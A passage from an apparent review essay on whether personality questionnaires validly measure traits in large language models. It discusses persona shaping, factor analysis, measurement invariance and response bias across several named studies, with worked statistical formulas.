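To establish criterion validity, Serapio-García and colleagues required personality scores to correlate with the 11 further scales in the same direction as in people, and at least as strongly. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly did well. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. In the larger instruction-tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models, openness correlated at 0.59 to 0.84 with seeing oneself as creative.

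Passing one of these checks is weak evidence on its own. Even the base version of PaLM 62B showed the expected link between agreeableness and low aggression, although its scores on the two Big Five questionnaires hardly agreed on average and its openness correlated negatively with creativity.

To explain the good results, Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms behind instruction following and language understanding also help models emulate traits in relation to "semantically-related" emotional and behavioural content. A sceptic could accept this explanation. For example, a model that has learned that kind people rarely hit others can give a kind character a low aggression score.

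*From Five Dimensions to Many* gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and asked the models to role-play each person on nine other psychological scales. The correlations between scales closely matched those in the human data, with an R² above 0.88 (R² is the share of variation in one set of numbers that another accounts for). The traits in that experiment belonged to the 816 people, so a model can reproduce the correlations that a criterion test measures while role-playing someone else.

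### What the factor analysis adds

The exploratory factor analysis in the appendix gives the positive view weaker support. For each of the thirteen models with suitable data, the team extracted five factors and named each factor after the trait whose items loaded on it most heavily. Because the team fixed the number at five, the analysis could not show whether four or seven factors would describe the answers better.

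They then compared each profile's position on a factor with its ordinary score for the same trait, which is the average of its answers. The correlations averaged 0.73 in Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.71 in GPT-4o, and the team took this as a sign that the ordinary scores capture the variation well enough. But some traits matched poorly. In GPT-4o the correlation was 0.90 for openness but 0.41 for extraversion, so the factor named extraversion shared only about 17% of its variance with the extraversion score. The corresponding correlation in Llama 2-Chat 70B was 0.19.

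Mixtral 8x7B Instruct shows the clearest mismatch between scale-level and item-level results. It meets both thresholds for agreement between the questionnaires, yet fewer than 45% of its IPIP-NEO items load on the expected factor. Averaging 60 items can produce an orderly scale even when many items do not behave as they do in people.

### Moving one trait at a time

If a questionnaire measures something, changing that thing should change the scores. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this by adding trait descriptions to the biographies. They started with Goldberg's list of 70 pairs of opposed adjectives, which other researchers had used to mark the Big Five in people. They adapted the list to the traits and subtraits of the IPIP-NEO and had a psychometrician fill the gaps, which gave them 104 adjectives.

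Words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" turn each adjective pair into nine levels. For extraversion, the character at level 4 is a bit introverted, a bit silent and a bit timid. The level 7 description includes "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous", and at level 9 "extremely" comes before every adjective for high extraversion. Five traits at nine levels make 45 personality descriptions, and combining each with all 50 biographies makes 2,250 profiles.

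The scores followed the prompts closely. As the prompted level of extraversion rose from 1 to 9, the median score of Flan-PaLM 540B rose from 1.07 to 4.98 on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o's rose from 1.02 to 4.90. The team used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently scores rise with the prompted level, regardless of how much they rise. GPT-4o's correlation was between 0.96 and 0.98 for every trait. The correlation can be high even when scores change little. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.80 for extraversion, although its median rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

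Traits that a prompt did not mention changed much less. In a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, median openness stayed near 3.00 while the team shaped the other four traits, although conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat. This is good evidence that such a model distinguishes the five traits and does not just make a character nicer or nastier overall.

Setting all five traits at once was harder. The team wrote 32 descriptions covering every combination of extremely low and extremely high trait levels. The average gap between low and high scores fell from about 3.5 points to 2.5 in GPT-4o, and from 3.1 to 1.3 in Llama 2-Chat 70B. Some interference is unsurprising because traits also overlap a little in people, but the drop in Llama 2-Chat 70B is large.

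Shaping is a less direct demonstration of validity in the realist, causal sense than it appears, because the researchers change the scores by changing the prompt. A description that calls a character "extremely predictable" nearly answers the item "prefer variety to routine". The scores would change in the same way whether the description had altered a disposition in the model or had only indicated which answers to give.

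### From questionnaires to social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues raise another objection to their own results, which psychologists call common method bias. Two questionnaires can agree simply because they share a method. A model that tends to give high ratings, for example, would do so on both questionnaires.

The researchers then took the largest model they had tested from each of four families (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) and gave it the same 2,250 profiles. Instead of asking it to rate test items, they asked it to write a list of Facebook status updates about work, family, friends, romance and other topics. They planned to collect 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM 540B and 1.125 million from each of the other models.

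A separate program, Apply Magic Sauce, then estimated Big Five traits from the updates. Its developers had trained it on real status updates from a dataset that was never public, so the language models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The team also expected that having the models write status updates would make them less likely to copy adjectives from the prompt.

Across the four models and five traits, questionnaire scores correlated with the personality ratings of the posts at 0.67 on average. Serapio-García and colleagues compare this with a human figure of 0.38 from *Automatic personality assessment through social media language*, in which Park, Schwartz and colleagues compared the writing of 66,732 Facebook users with their questionnaire answers. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the models' questionnaire answers "accurately capture latent LLM personality levels manifested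 in downstream behavior". This is their most ambitious claim, because "latent" implies that a trait underlies both the answers and the posts.

The human figure is not a ceiling. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* lists studies of Facebook text with correlations from 0.28 to 0.63, and the highest are close to the models' average. Correlations also grow with the spread of the sample. If the relation between questionnaire and posts stays the same and the spread of questionnaire scores increases by a factor u, a correlation of r becomes

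r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Doubling the spread would raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.63. Few Facebook users are as silent or as talkative as the extreme characters in the prompts, so those prompts may explain some of the models' advantage. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because four in five profiles target a different trait and leave the one in question near its usual level.

### The same prompt behind the score and the posts

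The posts test has a more basic problem. The same description of how extraverted the model's character is comes before both the questionnaire items and the request for posts. A model that plays the character consistently will give matching results, whether or not it has any traits of its own.

The reported figures make it possible to check roughly how much the prompt could explain. Suppose the prompted level affects both the score and the posts, and nothing else connects them. The prompted level then takes the place of the latent variable ξ in the common factor model, and the correlation between score and posts is a product of two others:

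corr(score, posts) = corr(level, score) × corr(level, posts)

For extraversion in GPT-4o, the two correlations are 0.98 and 0.83, so the prompt alone would produce a correlation of 0.81. The same calculation for all five traits in all four models gives an average of 0.73, slightly above the observed 0.67. The comparison is approximate because the 0.73 comes from rank correlations over the 450 profiles aimed at each trait, while the 0.67 comes from ordinary correlations over all 2,250. Still, the prompt seems enough to explain the agreement without assuming a disposition in the model.

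The wording of the task makes this more likely. The prompt required each update to "reflect the person's character and description", which is an instruction to role-play. Some published samples also repeat material from the prompt. One high-openness post by Flan-PaLM 540B includes "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is one of the adjectives for high openness. The narrator of a low-neuroticism sample is 32, lives with his parents, plays video games all day and eats take-out, and all of these details come from one of the 50 biographies. Serapio-García and colleagues chose the samples with the most extreme personality ratings, so typical posts may repeat less of the prompt.

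In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, GPT-4 role-played real people with varied Big Five profiles. Its answers agreed very well with those people's own answers, but were more internally consistent and had a more distinct factor structure. One should therefore expect high reliability and clean factors from a capable model playing a part. GPT-4's role-play became less robust as the roles grew more complex, similar to the drop Serapio-García and colleagues found when they set five traits at once.

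Researchers could control for the trait adjectives in the shared prompt by comparing only profiles with the same trait level. Each level of each trait has fifty profiles, which differ only in their biographies. If scores still predicted posts among those fifty, the adjectives could not be the reason, but the biographies could be. The model might, for example, consistently treat a roofer who drinks beer after work as less agreeable than a nurse who loves to read. That would show something about how models picture people, but it would still concern the character described in the prompt. A disposition belonging to the model should also appear when the prompt describes nobody. The team has published its data and code, so other researchers could at least run the comparison within levels.

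### How far the answer on common method bias reaches

The posts do answer the objection that the models' scores reflect only a habit of choosing high numbers. Such a habit cannot explain why Flan-PaLM 540B writes "hate", "nervous" and "sad" when given a high-neuroticism prompt, but "relaxing" and "wonderful" when given a low-neuroticism one. The questionnaire therefore measures something in these models that extends beyond the rating format.

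Prompted traits do not all carry over equally to a model's writing. Prompted openness correlated with the openness of Flan-PaLM 540B's posts at only 0.47, against 0.68 or more for the other four traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports a similar weakness. It measures six narrower traits in simulated people by three methods, one of which uses open-ended answers scored by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It then compares how strongly the same trait correlates when measured in two ways with how strongly different traits correlate when measured in the same way. If the first correlation is not stronger, the method is influencing the scores more than the trait is.

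The simulated people passed that check in 71% of 360 tests, and passed both it and two easier checks in 68%. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time. Creative imagination, an aspect of openness, passed the strict check in only 18% of its tests, and the paper attributes part of its apparent agreement to shared method. Common method bias therefore remains a problem for some traits, even when agreement for others persists after the method changes.

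The questionnaire answers and the status updates were also produced under the same prompt, and changing the method does not remove that problem. Serapio-García and colleagues' conditional claim still holds, because a prompt is one of its conditions. A company that uses a prompt to give its chatbot a fixed character wants to know whether a questionnaire completed under that prompt predicts how the chatbot will write under it, and for status updates it does. But the claim that the model has a latent personality needs evidence that does not come from the prompt, and the status updates provide none.

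Even the conditional claim may not hold far beyond tasks that ask the model to express a character. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested 11 models with personas and found human levels of reliability on the BFI, but correlations with behaviour of only about 0.06 to 0.07. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), demographic personas shifted questionnaire answers in the expected directions but did not coherently shift the probabilities of generated text. Serapio-García similarly warned in the Cambridge announcement that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks "with the same prompts".

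## The view that human trait structure is missing from model answers

The case for a synthetic personality is based mostly on scores for whole scales. Several research groups have looked at individual items instead and concluded that the human pattern of factor loadings is missing.

### The argument from failed invariance

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument with one item from the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI. In a sample of 470 people, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded 0.60 on openness and no more than 0.22 on any other trait. When GPT-4 completed the questionnaire 100 times, the item's loading on openness was 0.25. Openness accounted for 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's.

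Without measurement invariance, either the item does not measure openness properly in GPT-4, or GPT-4's answers do not depend on a trait like openness. Sühr and colleagues say it doesn't matter which, because in both cases nobody can use the item to measure GPT-4's personality.

The argument also needs the respondents to differ in openness about as much as people do. Suppose the item works identically in both groups, and v is the variance of openness among the respondents, with the human variance set to 1. The loading, in standardised form, is then

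loading = 0.6√v / √(0.36v + 0.64)

With v = 1 this gives 0.60, and with v = 0.12 it gives 0.25. A group that varied in openness only 12% as much as people do would therefore show GPT-4's loading, even with the item unchanged. The 100 respondents in this example were one model with one set of instructions, and they differed only through random sampling and the earlier answers in each conversation. For 18 of the 60 items, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Such a group would probably show a low loading whether or not GPT-4 is open to experience.

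### The first tests, on GPT and Llama models

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran earlier, larger experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Sühr and colleagues began with a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had answered online. For each respondent, they flipped the reverse-keyed answers as usual and then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the other items. Someone who answers consistently gets a difference of about 0, while a program that always agrees strongly gets 5 − 1 = 4. The human average was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which is very rare in people. The models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".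 The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, because people may prefer models that agree with them.

In the second experiment, they gave each model the BFI-2 with 100 short biographies like those Serapio-García and colleagues used. They ran a principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but summarises all the variance in the answers, not only the variance that items share. In human data, the items for each trait load on a separate component, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. None of the three models showed this pattern, although GPT-4 partly separated the reverse-keyed items from the rest.

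A confirmatory factor analysis measured the difference. The comparative fit index (CFI) indicates how much better a factor model reproduces the data than a model in which all items are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The table gives results for items presented in separate prompts, with alpha and the single-trait CFI averaged over the five traits.

| Respondent | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, each trait separately | CFI, all five traits together |
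|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Llama 2's alpha is nearly the same as the human one, but the factor model fits its answers far worse. Alpha measures reliability well only if the factor model behind it is roughly correct. Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that high alphas for language models mean little until someone has checked the fit. This is a serious problem for studies that report only alphas.

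The evidence that the models differ from people is weaker. The human data also do not meet the 0.95 standard, and GPT-4's results are close to the human ones when each trait is analyzed separately. The human figure for all five traits comes from the 50-item questionnaire, not the BFI-2. A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant, but they did not run the formal test because it requires an acceptable fit within each group.

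The researchers also split each trait into three narrower ones, for example extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy level. This raised the human CFI to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.50. The drop is odd because a model with three correlated narrow traits includes the single-trait model as a special case, so it should fit about as well or better. The researchers may have specified the model differently from the human study, or the estimation may have gone wrong.

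Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg collected their own human sample for *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024; journal version 2025), keeping 365 of 401 people from a representative British panel. They also requested 401 responses from each of three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures honesty-humility and five dimensions similar to the Big Five. The other has 42 items and covers dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

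GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's answers about dark traits had too little shared variance to analyse. On the HEXACO-60, the six-factor model fitted the human data only moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the six-factor model produced correlations between factors greater than 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not converge.

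Peereboom and colleagues then derived the factors from the data. The factors in the human data mostly matched the theory, with one extra. In both GPT models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever their topic. GPT-4 also had two small factors that made sense, with a few items each from honesty-humility and emotionality.

Analyzing scale scores alone would have led to quite different conclusions. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with the four dark traits, between −0.33 and −0.57. In GPT-4 the correlations were between −0.22 and −0.24, which a researcher could have taken as evidence of validity. In GPT-3.5 Turbo they were about +0.41, so higher honesty-humility scores went with higher dark trait scores.

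Here too the respondents were repeated runs of one model. The runs differed only in temperature and chance, and each contained all the items in a single prompt. If one person filled in the same form 401 times, the variation would mostly reflect mood and carelessness, and we would learn little about that person's character from a factor analysis of it. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if a model is more like an individual than a population, but reply that honesty and the dark traits should still correlate as theory predicts. This doesn't follow, because variation within one person need not match the differences between people.

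*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) found a similar failure outside the Big Five. None of the six models tested reproduced the four styles of humour that a standard questionnaire distinguishes in people, although subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with each other.

### Differences among 244 models

The July 2026 study by Zierahn and colleagues avoids the problem of repeated runs by using different models as respondents. It also begins by checking content validity, or whether the items suit what the test is meant to measure, a step that earlier studies mostly skipped. Zierahn and colleagues assessed five Big Five questionnaires and found that the original items, written for people, were not suitable enough for language models, but that items adapted for models could be.

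They gave the questionnaire that did best to 244 models from 49 families. Only 3% of the variance in scores was between models, so the questionnaire was of little use for telling them apart. The five factors did not appear either, because four of the five traits merged into one. Any two of these four had a correlation of at least 0.92, compared with an average of 0.19 for the Berkeley students.

Small differences between respondents cannot easily explain the merging of the four traits. Low variance in a trait usually weakens its correlations, as it did for GPT-4's openness, but these correlations are extremely strong. The little variation there was must have been almost entirely along one dimension. In the common factor model, a single latent variable with a loading of about 0.96 on each of the four traits would produce correlations of 0.92.

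The study also suggests that this variable may be how far training has pushed a model towards socially desirable traits. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and found that the further training moved scores systematically in that direction. If models differ mainly in the size of this shift, a model with a more desirable score on one trait will also have more desirable scores on the others. The four traits would then merge even if each item had a perfectly clear meaning to the model. This explanation fits the results, but comparing base and tuned models does not show that the same shift accounts for differences among the tuned ones.

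Zierahn and colleagues conclude that language models' Big Five scores do not measure a construct equivalent to human personality. This is the strongest evidence so far about differences between models, because the study has many respondents and uses items that suit them, but it is weaker evidence about any single model.

### A common dimension across 45 questionnaires

Models' answers do have structure, even if it is not the human one. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, anxiety, inner speech, political attitudes and well-being (*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 2026). The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In the basic prompt, the researchers assigned no persona and told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire.

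The researchers found one main dimension in the answers to each questionnaire and scored every model on it. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. If the questionnaires were unrelated, the largest component among 50 models would explain only about 8% by chance.

The 47.1% means that the main way models differ on one questionnaire is often related to the main way they differ on another, even when the questionnaires cover unrelated topics. It does not show that the Big Five merge into one trait, because each questionnaire, including the BFI-2, contributed a single score to the analysis, which left out any separate traits within it. The BFI-2's main dimension covered 30.4% of the variance in its items, and the researchers' procedure kept 11 dimensions in all.

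Plisiecki and colleagues think the component partly reflects "experiential self-attribution", a readiness to endorse statements about subjective states and bodily experiences. To investigate this, they gave the models the same items again and told them to answer as a prototypical human. For each item, they calculated

variance ratio = variance of neutral answers / variance of answers as a typical human

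When models are told to answer as a typical person would, they largely agree on the item "I can close my eyes and easily picture a scene that I have experienced". Their disagreement is 13.5 times as large without that instruction. The models all have the relevant knowledge about people, so they plausibly disagree about whether to claim the experience for themselves.

The researchers then gave each model a score that put more weight on items with high ratios. These scores correlated at 0.86 with the first component.

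Asking about a typical human made all answers more alike, reducing the typical variance by 61%. But a uniform reduction would not change which items have the highest ratios, and the ranking was fairly stable. When the researchers repeatedly split the models into two random groups of 25, the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.58 on average.

The correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that both measures use the same neutral answers. The weighted score also adds up answers without flipping the reverse-keyed items. Agreeing with either "is compassionate, has a soft heart" or "feels little sympathy for others" raises it, so a model that tended to give high numbers regardless of the item would score high. Some of the highest ratios also belong to items that have little to do with inner experience, such as "is persistent, works until the task is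 finished".

Human ratings provide a more direct test. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much an item concerns inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray someone. The researchers could match 289 of these items to the models' answers, and they used the ratings to predict how strongly the answers to each item correlated with the component.

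With the other ratings held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in inner-life content raised the predicted value by 0.23 standard deviations, and the same increase in social desirability lowered it by 0.41. The other four properties had no clear effect. Models high on the component therefore tend to agree more with statements about feelings and sensations and with statements that make the speaker look bad. The statement "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" fits both descriptions, and its correlation with the component is 0.82.

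Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items relate to the component. The 47.1% is a separate figure, which concerns differences between models. Some of the unexplained variation between items is noise, since models gave the same answer only 70.5% of the time when an identical prompt appeared twice. The rest could come from other aspects of the items' meaning. One of the items with the strongest positive correlations is "I consider the people I work with to be my friends", which isn't obviously about inner experience or a bad reputation.

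The students also rated how much each item depends on human bodies, relationships and institutions, but they barely agreed with each other (0.10 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement). The analysis therefore cannot reliably separate a reluctance to claim experiences from a reluctance to claim to live a human life.

Response coding may account for some of the noise. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", at −0.70. On the standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept this coding, the negative sign means that models that scored higher on the component tended to agree with the statement, as the experiential reading predicts.

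On that reading, the component mainly reflects how models describe themselves. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) develops this idea into a questionnaire written for models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most differences between models' Big Five scores to response bias.

### A mismatched instrument or an absent trait

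Sühr and colleagues compare personality tests for language models to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison presupposes that models lack traits, which is what critics would need to show. We know independently that robots have no pulse, but we have no such knowledge about traits in models. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality.

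A questionnaire written for humans could easily miss a trait that a model has. One HEXACO-60 item reads "I would feel afraid if I had to travel in bad weather conditions". A language model does not travel, so its response may depend on whether it answers as if it were a person. Two models with the same dispositions could therefore answer differently. With enough items of this kind, the human factor structure would not appear in the answers even if the models had stable traits.

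Zierahn and colleagues used adapted items, and four of the traits still merged. This makes it harder to argue that unsuitable wording is the main problem, because better items should have helped. Defenders can respond that models have their own traits, organised along other dimensions. That may be true, but it gives up the claim that Big Five questionnaires measure those traits, which is most of what the critics set out to refute.

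*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) instead objects to the standard applied to models. It argues that simulated people should not be expected to do better than real ones, since studies comparing human populations often fail to find adequate fit or measurement invariance. The human CFIs of 0.71 and 0.75 support this objection, and a model's failure to reach 0.95 is weak evidence that human trait structure is missing. But the critics also have evidence that does not depend on that cutoff. Peereboom and colleagues fitted the same factor model to people and language models and got a usable solution only for the people. The correlations of 0.92 between different traits in model answers are also far from the human pattern.

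Some newer models reproduce the human grouping of items when they simulate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's Big Five answers with those of "digital twins", which are models that receive information about a real person and answer on that person's behalf. It tests configural invariance, a weak condition that requires the same items to group together in both populations but allows their loadings to differ. Given only demographic details, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b met this condition. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus met it less well, and the procedure removed several items, including four reverse-keyed ones for agreeableness.

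This rules out the strongest version of the critics' view, that language models cannot produce answers with a human trait structure. The twins' answers vary because the people they represent vary, a source of variation that the repeated runs of GPT-4 lacked. But the structure may therefore come from those people, as in other role-play experiments, and it is not evidence that the Big Five describe how Gemma and Qwen differ when neither is assigned a persona.

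## The view that model profiles are mostly response bias

Language models get different scores from one another on personality questionnaires even when they answer without a persona. In their June 2026 study, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff argue that these differences have little to do with personality. They attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. The figure for people is 9% to 16%.

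The study tested 56 instruction-tuned models: 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. It treated each model as one respondent, presented each item in a separate chat and recorded the model's most likely answer. The instructions told the model to act as a respondent but did not describe a particular person.

The models completed 24 instruments for willingness to take risks and the IPIP-NEO, which counts as five instruments because it measures five traits. The risk instruments are a mix of questionnaires and tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, Meyer and colleagues used existing responses from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

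### Separating a trait from a bias

The method relies on reverse-keyed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's answer to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is their bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

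Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Call a respondent's average answer F for the forward items and R for the reverse items, without flipping any answers. Then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model rates neuroticism items on a scale from 1 to 5 and averages 4 on both the forward items, such as worrying, and the reverse items, such as staying calm. Its trait estimate is 3, the midpoint, because it agrees equally with both kinds, and its bias is 1. If it averaged 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items, its trait estimate would be 4 and its bias 0. With averages of 5 and 3, its trait estimate would be 4 and its bias 1.

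The agreement index that Sühr and colleagues used in 2023 is exactly twice this bias estimate, so their results correspond to a bias of 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

Meyer and colleagues then ask whether trait or bias varies more between respondents. Bias enters F and R with the same sign and the trait enters with opposite signs, so

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of bias and trait across respondents. If trait and bias are unrelated, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and their correlation is

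ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Rearranging this gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. At 0, trait and bias contribute equally. The model is deliberately simple. It does not account for some items being easier to agree with than others, or for a preference for the middle of the scale or for both extremes.

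### Models and people on the same questionnaire

For neuroticism, the correlation between average scores on forward and reverse items is −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Models that agree more with the forward items also tend to agree more with the reverse ones, while people tend to do the opposite. By the formula, the bias share is 9% in people and 84% in models. The other four traits show the same contrast.

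| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models with varied answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The column for 51 models excludes five that gave the same number for all 300 items, including the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Such models would produce a positive correlation on their own. Without them, the bias share still ranges from about 78% to 87%.

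Larger open-weight models showed only slightly less bias than smaller ones. The correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits, and it was not statistically significant for any of them.

The proprietary models did better than the open-weight models. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about double on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open-weight models. Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive because there were only ten proprietary models.

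*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide when 22 models described themselves in terms of fictional character types. The closed models' descriptions were strongly structured, while those of most open models had weak or almost no structure.

### Why reverse-keyed items lower consistency

Meyer and colleagues use "response orthogonality" to mean the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. In practice this is the share p of reverse-keyed items, and it is most useful at 50%.

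The models appeared less consistent on instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, this share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average and Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, values that a researcher would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task.

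The response model explains the pattern. Before calculating consistency, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, which changes the sign of the bias in them. Two items with the same keying then have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and two with opposite keying have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². Averaged over all the pairs in a long questionnaire, this comes to

average covariance ≈ σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)²σ_b²

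If no items are reverse-keyed, all of the bias variance adds to the apparent consistency. If a quarter are reverse-keyed, only a quarter of the bias variance adds to it, and if half are, the bias cancels out. In a short balanced instrument, the average correlation between items can be negative, because more pairs of items are keyed in opposite directions than in the same direction.

This formula also limits what response bias can explain. Meyer and colleagues list the work of Serapio-García and colleagues among the results that need re-evaluation. But 40% to 60% of the items on each IPIP-NEO scale are reverse-keyed, so at most about 4% of the bias variance adds to the scale's consistency. GPT-4o's alphas of 0.95 or more on 60-item scales require an average correlation of at least 0.24 between items, and answers determined entirely by bias would produce only about 0.02. GPT-4o must have been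 responding to the items' content, although it was playing personas at the time.

### Checks on prompting, size and negation

To test whether the −0.95 correlation came from how they asked the questions, the researchers varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they read its written answer or its token probabilities, and whether the answer options were in the usual or reverse order. In all ten conditions, the correlation between reverse-keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the models at the median size of 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by no more than 0.09.

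Misread negation is another possible but unlikely cause. Reverse-keyed items often contain words such as "not", which language models handle unreliably, so a model might agree with both forward and reverse items because it misread the reverse ones. But when Meyer and colleagues removed the negated reverse items from the IPIP-NEO, the correlations between forward and reverse averages changed by only −0.03 to +0.08.

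These checks are convincing for the open-weight models. The proprietary models answered only under the standard conditions, so the study cannot show whether their results are equally robust.

The same concern applies to tests without an agree–disagree scale. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measures models' cultural values by asking them to choose between two reasonable courses of action. It omits Meyer and colleagues' statistics because neither option is the negation of the other, so no item is reverse-keyed. But in 129 of the 141 items Didenko and colleagues could classify, the second option was the one that raises the score. They acknowledge that a model that tended to pick second options would score higher whatever its values. A pilot with the order swapped found no substantial effect, but its records do not include the number of items or models.

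### Two profiles for one model

Meyer and colleagues also scored each model twice, once on only the forward items and once on only the reverse items. The model that averages 4 on both kinds of neuroticism item scores 4 on the forward items and, after flipping, 2 on the reverse items, so the choice of items could make it look anxious or calm. The gap between the two scores is always twice the bias.

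This analysis is the most direct evidence about individual models, because it does not depend on comparisons between models. The absolute bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones across the instruments with both kinds of item. Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. The bias was larger on risk instruments than on personality scales (0.51 against 0.30), perhaps because the training text contains more about personality tests.

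The human figure of 0.09 describes an average person, whose answers combine those of the whole sample. Meyer and colleagues prefer this comparison because averaging removes random noise, but it also removes individuals' real biases, since one person's yea-saying cancels another's nay-saying. Comparing the models with the median person is fairer to them, and in that comparison the proprietary models matched the median person on two traits.

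### When every model has similar traits

Even if response bias accounts for most of the variation between models' profiles, the models could still have traits, because training may have given them all similar ones.

Suppose that every model in a group is agreeable, with trait levels that average 4.2 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their biases average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The bias share is then

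0.2² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 80%

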